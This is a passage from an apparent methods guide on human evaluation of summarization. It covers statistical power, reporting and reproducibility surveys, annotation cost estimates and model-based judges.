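
| True difference (SD of 1 point) | Documents needed for 80% power | Power with 100 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | over 99% |
| 0.3 | 88 | 85% |
| 0.2 | 196 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 784 | 17% |

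The SD is the hardest figure to guess, and a pilot study is the best way to estimate it. Pairing usually reduces it. If each system's scores have an SD of 1 and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the SD of their difference is also 1. With no correlation, it would be 1.41, and detecting a difference of 0.2 points would take 392 documents.

The formula assumes independent differences, so it is too optimistic when a few people judge everything. Suppose annotators' personal preferences between the two systems vary with an SD of 0.2 points. The average preference of three annotators then has a standard error of 0.2/√3, or about 0.12. Multiplying this by 2.8 gives the smallest difference between the systems, as judged by annotators in general, that the study could detect with 80 percent power. That limit is about 0.32 points, however many documents the three annotators read. With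 60 annotators, it falls to about 0.07.

A simulation can take all of this into account. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend these steps before any data collection:

1. Choose the statistical test and the smallest difference worth finding.
2. Assume values for how much documents and annotators vary, from a pilot or earlier studies.
3. Generate thousands of artificial studies with that difference built in.
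4. Run the test on each. The share with a significant result in the right direction is the power.

They applied this to a common design with 100 items and three workers per item, using the variation in several large sets of ratings. With the high variation found in most of those sets, the design had too little power to detect differences between systems smaller than 0.2 of the scale's range, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even with low variation, reliably detecting a difference of 0.05 of the range, or 0.2 points, would have taken ten or more workers per item.

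Card and colleagues conclude that many human evaluations need more workers per item. They were adding workers to a fixed set of items, which increases the budget, so their conclusion need not conflict with Steen and Markert's advice. If the budget is fixed and more documents are available, the calculation above favours new documents, with enough different annotators to judge them.

Preference studies need similar sample sizes. If 65 percent of people prefer system B, a study that asks 100 people has over an 80 percent chance of detecting that preference, compared with only about 30 percent for a study that asks 25.

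A significant result from a small study can also mislead. With 100 documents and an SD of 1, an observed difference must be about 0.2 points or more to be significant. If the true difference is 0.1, every significant result in the right direction will be about twice the true value or more, and a few significant results will favour the wrong system. Calculating power afterwards from the observed difference does not reveal the problem, because the observed difference is itself exaggerated.

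## What published studies report, and whether they can be repeated

Card and colleagues recommend calculating statistical power before collecting data. When Mei and colleagues read 284 recent papers with a human evaluation, they found no sample size based on such a calculation. Nearly a quarter of the papers did not give the number of annotators.

The 284 papers come from conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Mei and colleagues began with 9,172 papers from five conference series between 2023 and 2025 and looked for those on long-form generation, which covers free text such as summaries, dialogue and stories but not translations or computer code. They used keywords and a vote by three language models to narrow the set to 3,620 papers, of which 1,891 appeared to include a human evaluation. Five people then checked by hand a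 sample of papers from 2024 and 2025, drawn from four of the series. Of the 284 that qualified, 26 were about summarization.

The five coders recorded whether each paper reported 20 details of its evaluation. The table gives a selection.

| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Dimensions judged | 98% |
| Number of texts judged | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Anything about the annotators' background | 71% |
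| Reasons for choosing the dimensions | 52% |
| Guidelines for annotators | 52% |
| Inter-annotator agreement | 46% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Annotation screen or its code | 28% |
| Steps to ensure good annotation | 22% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | just under 10% |
| Power analysis | 0% |

The median paper reported seven of the 20 details, and only five papers reported more than 13. Not every detail applies to every study, but Mei and colleagues expected most studies to report 15 or 16. They also coded leniently, counting any mention of a detail, however vague. With 284 papers, a share near 50 percent could be off by about six points either way, even if the coders made no mistakes.

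Among papers that reported these numbers, the medians were three annotators and 170 judged texts, and the number of texts ranged from 10 to 23,040. If the 170 texts are two systems' summaries of 85 documents, and the difference between the two ratings for each document has a standard deviation of one point, the study can reliably detect an average difference of about 0.3 points. Many published differences between systems are smaller than that.

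Yes/no questions appeared in 26 percent of papers, pairwise choices in 22 percent, Likert scales with worded points in 22 percent, purely numeric scales in 21 percent, sorting into categories in 13 percent and rankings in 3 percent. Some papers used several forms, so the share using either kind of scale may be as high as 43 percent. Scales are probably still the most common form.

Half of the papers that described their annotators called them domain experts, and 13 percent used their own authors as annotators. An author who recognises their own system's output may favour it, so readers need to know when authors did the judging.

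Mei and colleagues also offer a model paragraph describing their own coding, short enough to fit in any paper. Its agreement figures differ from those in their method section. For yes/no questions, the paragraph gives 73 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.54, while the method section gives 81 percent and 0.51. For multiple-choice questions, the paragraph gives kappas of 0.25 to 0.3, while the method section gives 0.46 to 0.52. Both passages describe a test on five papers, so one set of figures may come from an earlier draft or an earlier round of coding. The main findings rest mostly on yes/no questions, where the two kappas are close, but readers would need the coders' original answers to tell which figures are right.

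### Whether human evaluation is becoming rarer

The counts from Mei and colleagues also show how many long-form papers included a human evaluation each year. ACL and EMNLP are the two largest of the five conference series.

| Conference | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 192 of 289 (66%) | 177 of 275 (64%) | 351 of 806 (44%) |
| EMNLP | 196 of 355 (55%) | 256 of 381 (67%) | 376 of 912 (41%) |
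| All five series | 446 of 731 (61%) | 573 of 871 (66%) | 872 of 2,018 (43%) |

The share of papers on long-form text that included a human evaluation fell steeply in 2025, but the number that did rose. Papers on long-form text more than doubled in a year, and most of the additional ones had no human evaluation. Papers with a human evaluation of long-form text rose slightly as a share of all papers at these conferences, from 19 percent in 2023 to 22 percent in 2025.

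The language models that sorted the papers also made mistakes. Of the 356 papers in the original sample, 72 did not qualify. By 2025 many NLP papers used a language model to write some text, so the "long-form" group may have grown to include papers in which that text was incidental.

*Never Truly Out of Fashion* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek, 2026), a larger survey, found no decline. It searched 24,291 papers on text generation for phrases that indicate a human evaluation. Each year from 2018, between 34 and 42 percent of papers contained such a phrase, with no significant trend. The set includes machine translation, where human evaluation is less common, and a phrase search can miss evaluations or count passing mentions. The two surveys are compatible if the number of human evaluations has grown as fast as the field, while the number of papers on long-form text has grown faster.

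Some specialist areas have few human evaluations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025) found them in only 20 percent of studies, and only 9 percent of those studies used legal experts. No sample exceeded 50 summaries, which the survey describes as quite small.

### One name for many qualities

Nearly all papers name the qualities they evaluate, but readers may not be able to tell from a name what annotators judged. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) collected 165 papers from two decades of specialist conferences on text generation. The papers contained 478 evaluations of single qualities, under 204 names. Howcroft and colleagues grouped the evaluations by what each seemed to measure and arrived at 71 qualities.

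"Fluency" stood for 15 different qualities or combinations of qualities, including grammaticality, readability and how human the text seemed. "Readability" stood for ten and "coherence" for eight. Authors also used different names for the same quality.

Many papers gave readers no way to resolve the confusion. For 279 of the 478 evaluations (58 percent), the paper did not define the quality being scored, and for 311 (65 percent) it did not give the question that annotators answered. Fifty of the questions mixed several qualities, such as how grammatical and readable a text was, which left annotators with no good answer if they found a text grammatical but hard to read.

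The count of 15 meanings of fluency is uncertain. When Howcroft and colleagues tested their own agreement on which quality a paper had measured, alpha was between 0.12 and 0.25, so another team might have counted 12 meanings, or 20. Because they were specialists who spent almost half an hour on each paper, their disagreement is further evidence that the papers were unclear.

Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design*, argue that the field needs a standard set of names and definitions for quality criteria, because without one nobody can safely combine the results of independent studies.

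### Attempts to run old studies again

Repeating a published evaluation is a more demanding test of it. In the ReproHum project, laboratories in several countries planned to repeat a set of human evaluations under controlled conditions. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes how few studies the project could use.

| Stage | What remained |
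|---|---|
| Papers from 2018 to 2022 that mention "human evaluation" and "participants" | 177 papers |
| New human evaluation, at a cost of no more than about $2,000 and without highly specialised judges | 116 papers |
| The author replied to emails | 45 papers |
| The author supplied enough information to continue | 20 papers with 28 experiments |
| All the details that the team needed were clear | 15 papers with 20 experiments |

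Even with the authors' help, the team had the details for only 13 percent of the 116 suitable papers. Authors who did not help most often said that they had left the university post, usually a graduate student position, and that nobody had kept the files. Some company researchers could not share information for business reasons.

From public information alone, the team could have repeated fewer than 5 percent of the 116. A companion paper, *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023), checked this figure on a new random sample of 20 papers. It again found that 5 percent had published the system outputs and the form that annotators filled in, but this was only one paper. Across the sample's 26 experiments, the total number of judged items was clear for 22, the number of participants for 14, and the instructions for only three.

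The team then chose six experiments to repeat and found faults in five of them:

- Wrong figures in the published paper made systems look better or worse than they were.
- The number of judged items in the paper did not match the files.
- The researchers had meant to shuffle the texts, but an error left them in a fixed order.
- Annotators had done very different amounts of work, although the paper gave equal numbers.
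- The researchers had improvised attention checks for only some annotators, then barred those who failed but kept their finished work.
- The researchers had used the answers of one preferred annotator instead of an average.

*Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, by Thomson, Reiter and Belz, reports flaws in every experiment they selected, such as loading the wrong systems' outputs. Most of these flaws can't be seen in a published paper, and the team found them only because they asked for the experiments' files.

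The project changed its design because repeating a faulty experiment exactly would repeat the fault. It standardised each study, corrected it where necessary, and planned two new runs in different laboratories to compare with each other.

### How closely the results matched

In *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) bring together 26 evaluations, each of a single quality, that one or two other laboratories had repeated. Their main measure, CV*, is the spread of a system's scores across runs as a percentage of the average score. They shift each scale to start at zero and correct for the small number of runs. Eight of the 26 evaluations repeated well (a CV* up to about 10), 13 moderately (up to about 30) and five poorly (above 30 or so).

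The project could repeat only studies with unusually good records, so the results for human evaluation in general may be worse. The table shows some of the evaluations closest to those used for summaries, though not all the texts were summaries.

| Quality | Form of the judgement | Judges per run | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Best and worst of four | 7 | 1 |
| Informativeness | Rating from 0 to 2 | 3 | 7 |
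| Informativeness | Rating from 1 to 5 | 4 | 56 |
| Overall quality | Better of two | 4 | 34 |
| Supported facts | Count | 131 to 167 | 12 |
| Contradicted facts | Count | 131 to 167 | 85 |
| Redundancies | Count | 2 | 150 |

Three evaluations of "informativeness" fall near opposite ends of the range, so readers can tell little from a dimension's name about whether its scores will repeat. The best result came from cross-lingual summaries, which are written in a different language from the source text. Both runs ranked the three systems and the human reference in the same order, with almost identical scores.

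CV* is high for contradictions and redundancies partly because it divides by the average. If judges count 4.0 supported facts per text in one run and 4.2 in another, CV* is 5. If they count 0.2 and 0.4 contradicted facts, CV* is 66, although the gap is the same. The second gap still matters to a reader who wants to know a system's error rate, because judges counted twice as many errors in one run as in the other.

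The evaluation of overall quality compared two systems that summarize long documents by selecting sentences. Judges ranked the better summary 1 and the other 2. The systems' average ranks were 1.38 and 1.57 in the original study and 1.27 and 1.33 in the first repeat. The order reversed in the second repeat, at 1.49 and 1.46, but a gap of 0.03 on about 60 items is better read as a tie. The second repeat therefore neither confirmed nor refuted the original result.

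Another case is more troubling for factuality studies. Two people checked three systems' definitions of scientific terms for factual errors. Both found an error in 16, 33 and 67 percent of the systems' definitions, which gave the study a clear winner. When two new people repeated the check, the figures were 57, 51 and 54 percent, with no clear winner. With only two checkers, one person's strictness or carelessness can decide the outcome.

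Repeated evaluations sometimes rank systems in the same order even when the scores change. When researchers repeated an evaluation of questions and answers for children's stories, readability scores fell by 0.57 to 0.94 points on a five-point scale, but the order stayed the same. However, none of the older repeats that the 2023 companion paper reviewed kept the same order on every quality measured.

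Evaluations with more judges and fewer answer options tended to give more similar results when repeated. Comparisons between texts were also somewhat more repeatable than direct ratings, with an average CV* of 16 against 23. But these features often occurred together, so 26 evaluations are too few to show which of them helps.

### Datasheets and their limits

One response to missing details is a standard form. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) presents the latest version of one such form, the Human Evaluation Datasheet. It has five parts: the paper and its resources; the systems; the sample of texts, the annotators and the design; the qualities judged; and ethics. Researchers complete the part on qualities separately for each quality, giving both their own name for it and the closest name from a standard list.

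The new version of the form was revised based on experience with earlier ones. For example, it replaces a single question about the kind of evaluators with four: whether they were domain experts, whether they were paid, whether the researchers already knew them, and whether any had helped write the paper. The form runs in a web browser and produces an appendix ready for the paper.

Belz and Thomson recommend completing the datasheet before the experiment, as part of a public plan, and updating it afterwards if something had to change. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) notes that researchers can answer most of the questions at that stage. A dated plan also makes it harder to invent exclusion rules after seeing the results.

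Belz and Thomson accept that the form takes a long time to fill in, especially for first-time users, but they believe from experience, without having measured it, that the benefits far outweigh the effort. The answers may also go unchecked. Mei and colleagues point out that authors complete such checklists themselves and that reviewers rarely audit them. Conferences already had checklists during the years they studied, yet the median paper reported seven of 20 details.

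The ReproHum team found that authors could feel they had covered every question on a datasheet and still leave room for misunderstanding. A datasheet is therefore a good index to a study's files but a poor substitute for them. For example, if a datasheet says "We shuffled the summaries", readers could check that claim against a file listing the order each annotator saw.

### The minimum record

To rerun a summary evaluation, another team needs at least the following:

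| Part of the record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Texts | Every source, reference and candidate exactly as annotators saw it, with each system's version, prompt and settings |
| Form | The screens, instructions, definitions, worked examples and exact wording of every question |
| Rules for judging | The evidence that annotators could use, how finely they split facts and how they treated repeats |
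| Annotators | Their number, language and expertise, how the researchers recruited, tested, trained and paid them, and any ties to the researchers |
| Assignment | Which annotator judged which texts, and in what order |
| Raw answers | One row per judgement, with codes instead of names, including answers that the researchers later excluded |
| Analysis | The planned comparison, the reason for the sample size, the rules for excluding and combining answers, and the code that produces the published figures |

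The candidate summaries matter because developers change and withdraw models, so the same prompt may not produce the same summary a year later. The form matters because of the confusion over names. Raw answers let readers recalculate the results and find mistakes like those in the ReproHum studies.

Researchers may be unable to publish some of this, such as patients' records or a company's documents. They can still release the form, the rules and a few invented examples, and keep the rest where colleagues can find it after a student leaves.

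The ReproHum team suggests having an outsider fill in a study's datasheet to see where that person gets stuck. The same test works for the whole record. Before publication, a colleague who took no part in the study can try to set it up from the files and judge a few summaries. Any question the colleague has to ask points to something missing from the record.

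## What human judgement costs in hours and money

Most of the cost of a human evaluation is working time, so researchers can estimate it before they hire anyone. If each annotator reads a source once and then judges every system's summary of it, the working time is:

time = D × A × (r + S × j)

- D: documents
- A: annotators per document
- r: minutes to read one source
- S: systems
- j: minutes to judge one summary

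Suppose a study compares six systems on 100 documents, with three annotators per document. If reading a source takes ten minutes and judging each summary takes five, an annotator spends 10 + 6 × 5 = 40 minutes on each document. Three annotators for each of 100 documents therefore need 200 hours in total, which cost $5,000 at $25 an hour.

If each source takes ten hours to read, the study needs 3,150 hours and costs $78,750. Reading takes up 95 percent of that time, compared with a quarter in the first study. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), a study of contradictions between peer reviews, limited annotators to six hours a day to reduce fatigue. Under that limit, three people would need 175 working days to complete the 3,150 hours.

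Hourly rates vary even more than reading times. For *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal chatbots in China, researchers paid undergraduates $7 an hour and experts with master's degrees in law $15. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reports $30 for postgraduates in language processing, and *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) reports slightly more for expert examiners. According to *Metric Match* (2026), oncologists can charge up to $500 an hour. The 200-hour study would cost $3,000 with the legal experts and up to $100,000 with the oncologists.

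### Training, pilots and rejected work

The formula covers only judgements that researchers keep, so the table adds other costs to the $5,000 study. It assumes that researchers reject a quarter of all submitted work, test 20 applicants for two hours each, run a pilot on ten documents and pay the hiring platform a 20 percent fee.

| Item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that researchers keep | 200 | $5,000 |
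| Rejected work | 67 | $1,667 |
| Tests for applicants | 40 | $1,000 |
| Pilot | 20 | $500 |
| Platform fee | | $1,633 |
| Total | 327 | $9,800 |

These assumptions are realistic. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) also used a two-hour test, and the prices in the Lightweight Pyramid study imply a 20 percent fee.

A quarter may be too low an estimate of how much work has to be rejected. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers decided whether "they" meant one person or several. Their answers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but 100 usable examples cost $93.33 because the researchers also had to pay for answers they could not use. Local students had a higher initial price, $68.75 per 100 examples, but cost less per usable example. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 crowd workers marked errors in machine-written highlights, and only 24 percent of them passed the attention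 checks. Keeping only the work of those who passed would have roughly quadrupled the price of each annotation.

The $9,800 still excludes the researchers' time. In the clinical note study, Moramarco and colleagues trained five clinicians and then met each one weekly for eight weeks. If the 40 or so meetings lasted an hour each, supervision took one hour for every four hours the clinicians worked.

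### How long judgements take

The clinicians each spent about 30 hours on the study, and together they corrected 1,425 notes. That is about six minutes per note, including listening to the consultations and taking notes.

The software timed only the corrections, which averaged 136.4 seconds for a machine-written note and 96.5 seconds for a human one. For each consultation, a clinician spent about 11 minutes correcting five notes, out of a total of about 32 minutes, so a budget based on correction times alone would have covered only a third of the hours. Listening to the recording took roughly another ten minutes, and the rest presumably went on note-taking, listing errors and writing comments.

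Annotators also get faster with practice. *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues, 2021) describes a pilot in which three doctors took an average of 36 minutes on the first consultation and 23 on later ones. A pilot that stops after one task will therefore overestimate the cost of the main study.

The pilot's published times also vary by annotator. One doctor averaged 73 seconds per correction and another 203. The faster doctor fixed only substantial problems, while the slower one edited extensively. A low value of j can therefore mean that an annotator is less thorough.

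Time limits have the same risk. In *GenAudit*, Krishna, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave four people, the best of 23 applicants, three minutes to check each news summary for planted errors. These checkers found only 62.2 percent of the wrong words on their own, and 79.4 percent with software that suggested corrections and showed evidence.

Short texts with short sources are quicker to check. In the table-to-text study by Sundararajan and colleagues, annotators took about three hours to mark the errors in 60 outputs, or three minutes each. A study can look cheap because its researchers did most of the work themselves. In this one, the two additional annotators were volunteers, and one of the researchers annotated all 1,837 outputs, which at the same pace would have taken 92 hours, worth $2,300 at $25 an hour.

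### The price of checking one claim

Four studies checked claims against very different evidence:

- Min and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour to revise machine-made lists of facts from short biographies and check them against Wikipedia. Each biography cost $4 and contained about 34 facts.
- Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, timed freelancers who checked summaries clause by clause against science fiction stories of about 5,200 words.
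- Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, paid $200 per book to have one reader check the claims in five summaries of it.
- Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had three professional annotators check each claim in chatbot answers against up to ten web pages.

The table gives the approximate time and price for one annotator to check one claim, mostly calculated from published totals. It also includes *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual collection of claims that annotators checked at a rate of about 350 an hour.

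| Study | Time per claim | Price per claim |
|---|---|---|
| *MUCH* | 10 seconds | |
| Min and colleagues | 17 to 28 seconds | $0.12 |
| Krishna and colleagues, *LongEval* | 41 seconds | $0.17 to $0.19 |
| Kim and colleagues | 5.4 minutes | $1.65 |
| Niwa and colleagues | | $2.50 |

The highest price per claim is about 20 times the lowest, so budgeting by the claim is unreliable unless the evidence and the task are similar. Kim and colleagues asked for a written reason and, where relevant, quotations from the book, which take much longer than ticking a box. Niwa and colleagues paid three annotators a total of $7.50 per claim. An answer contained 11 claims on average, so checking one answer cost about $85.

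Reading time and judging time are also hard to separate in the *LongEval* data. Annotators took a median of 41 seconds per clause overall, but 116 seconds per clause for the first five in a summary. They sped up as they got to know the source, so the times for the first few judgements include part of the reading time, r.

### When the source is a book

The $78,750 estimate for ten-hour sources assumes that judging a summary still takes five minutes. In the study by Kim and colleagues, annotators needed about 11 hours to judge five summaries of a book, or about 2.2 hours each, even though they had already read the book for pleasure. At that rate, the ten-hour example would take 6,960 hours and cost $174,000.

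Hiring people who had already read the book avoided paying for about six hours of reading, which would have added about $110 to the $200 fee. This estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute and the average book length of 121,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 90,000 words. But this approach works only for texts that people read anyway, not for court records or internal reports. Kim and colleagues also wanted books too recent for the models to have seen in training, so they could use only the 26 that their 14 annotators happened to have read. Finding three annotators who had read each book would have been much harder.

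In *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), annotators read only the summaries, not the books, and marked passages that confused them. Each summary took 30 minutes and cost $15 to annotate, so 200 summaries of 100 books cost $3,000. But these annotators could judge only coherence, so they would not have caught a clear summary that got the plot wrong.

Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers that used datasets with summaries averaging at least 150 words, and found that 73 percent included no human evaluation of those summaries. Twenty papers explicitly mentioned the time, difficulty or expense of human evaluation.

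### What drives the cost of each protocol

Protocols differ in how much work annotators do once per source and how much they repeat for every summary.

| Protocol | Once per source | For every summary | Main driver of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Read the source, if the dimension requires it | Give one score per dimension | Length of the source |
| Fact counts | Read the source and count the reference's facts | Count the candidate's facts and compare them with both texts | Length of the candidate |
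| Pyramid | Write several references and merge their content into SCUs | Match the candidate to the SCUs | Number of references and trained annotators |
| ACUs | Split one reference into units | Answer one yes/no question per unit | Number of units |
| Claim checking | Read the source or collect evidence | Split the candidate and find evidence for each claim | Number of claims and difficulty of the search |

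Ratings are usually the cheapest judgements to collect. For *RAVEL* (2026), people with training in writing scored nine machine-written texts for $10, or $1.11 per score. But noisy ratings can cost more in the end. In *LongEval*, annotators' faithfulness scores for the same summary had an average standard deviation of 14.0 points out of 100 when they rated it as a whole and 7.8 when they judged each clause. Matching the precision of the clause method by averaging whole-summary ratings would take about (14.0/7.8)², or 3.2, times as many annotators. Judging clauses is therefore cheaper for the same precision if it takes less than 3.2 times as long as one whole-summary rating, including reading time. This is most likely with long sources, because each extra annotator has to read the source.

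Cheaper annotators can be a false economy because their labels may be less accurate. When Krishna and colleagues planted errors in half the clauses of a test, crowd workers labelled 62 percent of the clauses correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Freelancers with professional writing experience labelled 90 percent correctly.

### When a new model version arrives

Judgements of a model's old summaries do not apply to the new ones that its next version writes. If the next version of the Alder candidate corrected "six months" but added that two people were hurt, the old faithfulness score would not reflect either change. The label on a single claim can be reused if the source is unchanged and the new summary makes exactly the same claim, but somebody has to confirm that the claims match.

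Old ratings also can't be safely compared with new ones, because the new annotators may be stricter and annotators often score a summary relative to the others they see that day. To measure such a shift, researchers should have the new annotators rate at least one old system again.

Evaluating a new version therefore costs more after a study than during it. In the 200-hour study, including a seventh system from the start would add 25 hours ($625). Evaluating it alone a few months later would take 75 hours ($1,875), because annotators would have to read the sources again, and including an old system for comparison would raise the total to 100 hours ($2,500). If each source took ten hours to read, the seventh system would still add only 25 hours at the start, but evaluating it alone later would take 3,025 hours. Researchers can keep the sources, references, instructions and content units, and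 perhaps the trained annotators, but they have to pay again for reading and judging.

### Ways to save, and what they lose

**Sharing one reading across systems saves hours.** The cost formula already includes this saving. If annotators read the source again for each of the six summaries, the 200-hour study would take 450 hours. Min and colleagues put three systems' biographies of the same person into one task to save time, and the *GenAudit* annotators worked through all the summaries of a document together. But one summary can influence how annotators judge the next. Someone who notices a wrong repair time in the first summary will look for it in the others, so later summaries get a stricter check. Shuffling the order for each annotator spreads this effect across systems but doesn't remove it.

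**Using fewer annotators per document** reduces the hours needed, and no other method here saves as much for both short and long sources. Min and colleagues had two people label 10 percent of their data and one person label the rest. The same plan would cut the 200-hour study to 73 hours and the ten-hour version from 3,150 hours to 1,155. But no second person checks the other 90 percent, so one careless annotator can spoil the scores of many individual summaries.

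**Annotators can judge a sample of the clauses.** Krishna and colleagues tested this by drawing random halves of the clauses from their completed annotations. Scores from these halves ranked summaries much as the full scores did, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.78 to 0.89. The correlation is somewhat inflated because the full scores include the same judgements. The standard deviation between annotators rose by 30 to 40 percent.

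Checking half the clauses saves less than half the time, because annotators still have to read the source. If j falls from 5 to 2.5 minutes, the 200-hour study takes 125 hours, but the 3,150-hour study still takes 3,075. Sampling is also a poor way to find rare errors. If a summary has one wrong clause, an annotator who checks half the clauses has a 50 percent chance of missing it. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge this limit but found many errors in the systems of the time. The limit matters more with current models, which make fewer errors. Giving each annotator a separate random half helps, because three annotators then cover about 88 percent of the clauses.

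**Reading only selected passages** would save the most time with long sources, but it is risky for judging faithfulness. Kim and colleagues found that half of the unfaithful claims needed indirect reasoning to refute, and some of their annotators said the whole book was the right evidence for a broad claim. An annotator with a few passages also can't tell whether an event is missing from the source or only from those passages. In *LongEval*, highlighting relevant sentences sped up the first few judgements but saved no time overall, and annotators said they still needed to read the whole text.

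For their crowdsourced version of the Pyramid method, Shapira and colleagues paid $4.80 per topic to create content units and $5.40 per topic to check one system against them. For 20 topics and 22 systems, they spent $96 on creating units and $2,376 on checking. Reusing the units would therefore save only 4 percent if they repeated the whole evaluation, but it would cut the cost of evaluating one new system almost in half, from $204 to $108. These prices exclude the reference summaries, which DUC had already supplied. Using three workers per unit instead of five would save about $43 per system, but the scores would match the expert Pyramid scores less well.

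Reuse saves far more time with long sources, because annotators who match units don't need to read them. Suppose one person reads each of the 100 ten-hour sources and writes a reference. The reading takes 1,000 hours, plus time for writing the references and units. Three annotators who each need five minutes per summary could then check a new system in 25 hours of combined work. But the scores would have the usual drawbacks of a single reference, and the annotators wouldn't notice invented facts.

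A second person can check findings instead of repeating the search. Chang and colleagues paid about $2.50 for each confusing passage that their annotators marked, but only about 25 cents to have another annotator confirm or reject a mark. The second annotators agreed with about 80 percent of the human marks. Niwa and colleagues tested their factuality labels by showing two new people 50 claims with the evidence passages already selected. All three sets of labels matched on 94 percent of the claims. This kind of check catches false alarms cheaply, but the second person can't find errors that the first one missed, or contrary evidence on pages they aren't shown.

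**Reserving experts for hard items can save money.** If a study has 1,000 claims that take three minutes each to label, an expert at $100 an hour would need 50 hours and cost $5,000. Two crowd workers at $15 an hour could each label every claim for a combined $1,500. If they disagreed on 200 claims, the expert could settle those for $1,000, for a total of $2,500.

The SummEval results suggest that two crowd workers can agree on a wrong answer, in which case the expert never sees the claim. For another $500, the expert could check 100 randomly chosen claims on which the workers agreed. If the expert overturns many of these labels, the workers are unsuitable and using them doesn't really save money.

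## Combining a small human sample with automatic scores

Researchers can also save money by having a model judge score every summary and people score only a few. They can then use the human scores to measure how far off the judge is on average and correct its results.

### Giving a model judge the annotators' rubric

The simplest model judge receives the same instructions as an annotator. Nguyen and Ghose (2026) publish such prompts for the SummEval data in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*. Each prompt states the task, defines one dimension largely in SummEval's words, supplies the article and the summary, and asks only for a score from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues instead put the source and all six summaries into one prompt and asked for every score and a ranking at once, as they had asked of their annotators.

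A language model judge's score can be a fraction. Before the model writes a digit, it assigns a probability to each option, and researchers can record the average weighted by these probabilities. If the model gives 4 a 60 percent probability and 5 a 40 percent probability, the score is 4.4. Narayanan (2026) scored summaries this way in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*.

Small choices in the prompt, such as the grading scale, affect the scores. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales on six benchmarks and found that people and models agreed most on a scale from 0 to 5. A finer scale may add little. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes an earlier test in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10, but its scores separated only three levels of quality.

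Worked examples in the prompt can also bias a judge. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the examples given to a judge that accepted or rejected answers to questions. When most examples were acceptances, the judge accepted far more answers than people did, which raised measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one dataset and 15.6 on another. Examples that were mostly rejections had no comparable effect.

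Nguyen and Ghose also tried replacing the single score with a checklist of 16 to 24 yes/no questions per dimension. They trained a small statistical model on human scores for half of the data to turn the answers into a score. They tested four judges: Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. The checklist and statistical model reduced the average difference between two judges from 0.64 to 0.16 points on the five-point scale.

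Such agreement proves little by itself, since judges that gave every summary a 4 would agree perfectly. The full method also came closest to the human scores on all four dimensions. But when the researchers used the share of "yes" answers directly as the score, the coherence scores were less accurate than those from the original prompt. The method therefore depended on the human scores used in training. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that clearer rubrics made model judges agree more with one another but not more with people.

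### Extracting and matching facts automatically

Models can also do the work of annotators who count facts. Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, divided it into three steps:

1. A person lists the key facts that the summary should contain. If nobody is available, a model extracts them from the reference.
2. The model compares each sentence of the candidate with the source and chooses one of the seven error types from FRANK, "other error" or "no error".
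3. The model decides which key facts the candidate expresses, and in which sentences.

The program then calculates three scores:

- Faithfulness = sentences without an error / all sentences
- Completeness = key facts expressed / all key facts
- Conciseness = sentences that express a key fact / all sentences

If the five facts in the Alder reference are the key facts, the candidate scores 3/5, or 0.60, on all three measures. Completeness is the same as recall, but the other two measures count sentences, so one wrong detail would fail the whole first sentence, which contains three facts. The sentence that repeats the closure counts towards conciseness because it expresses a key fact, so deleting it would lower that score to 2/4, or 0.50, even though the summary would be more concise.

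Song and colleagues tested the method on FRANK using GPT-4. It classified sentences as correct or incorrect with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group) of 86.4 percent. It was much worse at naming the type of error, with an average accuracy of 42.2 percent across the seven types and only 19.4 percent for wrong links between statements.

Newer programs check individual claims and can search for evidence. The four that Liu and colleagues ran on GPT-5.4 differ in what they count. SAFE rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, discards irrelevant claims and searches the web up to five times for each of the rest. VeriScore first removes opinions and other unverifiable claims. FaStFact skips the search when the model's confidence in its answer is very high. FActScore labels every fact as supported or not. The same summary can therefore get four different scores.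 The programs may still share mistakes, because all four ran on the same model.

For *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator checked 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing the models' answers. Depending on the benchmark, Qwen3-32B's answers differed from the annotator's on 10 to 14 percent of sentences, while those of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B differed on up to 29 percent. Some of these differences may be due to the annotator's mistakes.

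### How well judges match people on each dimension

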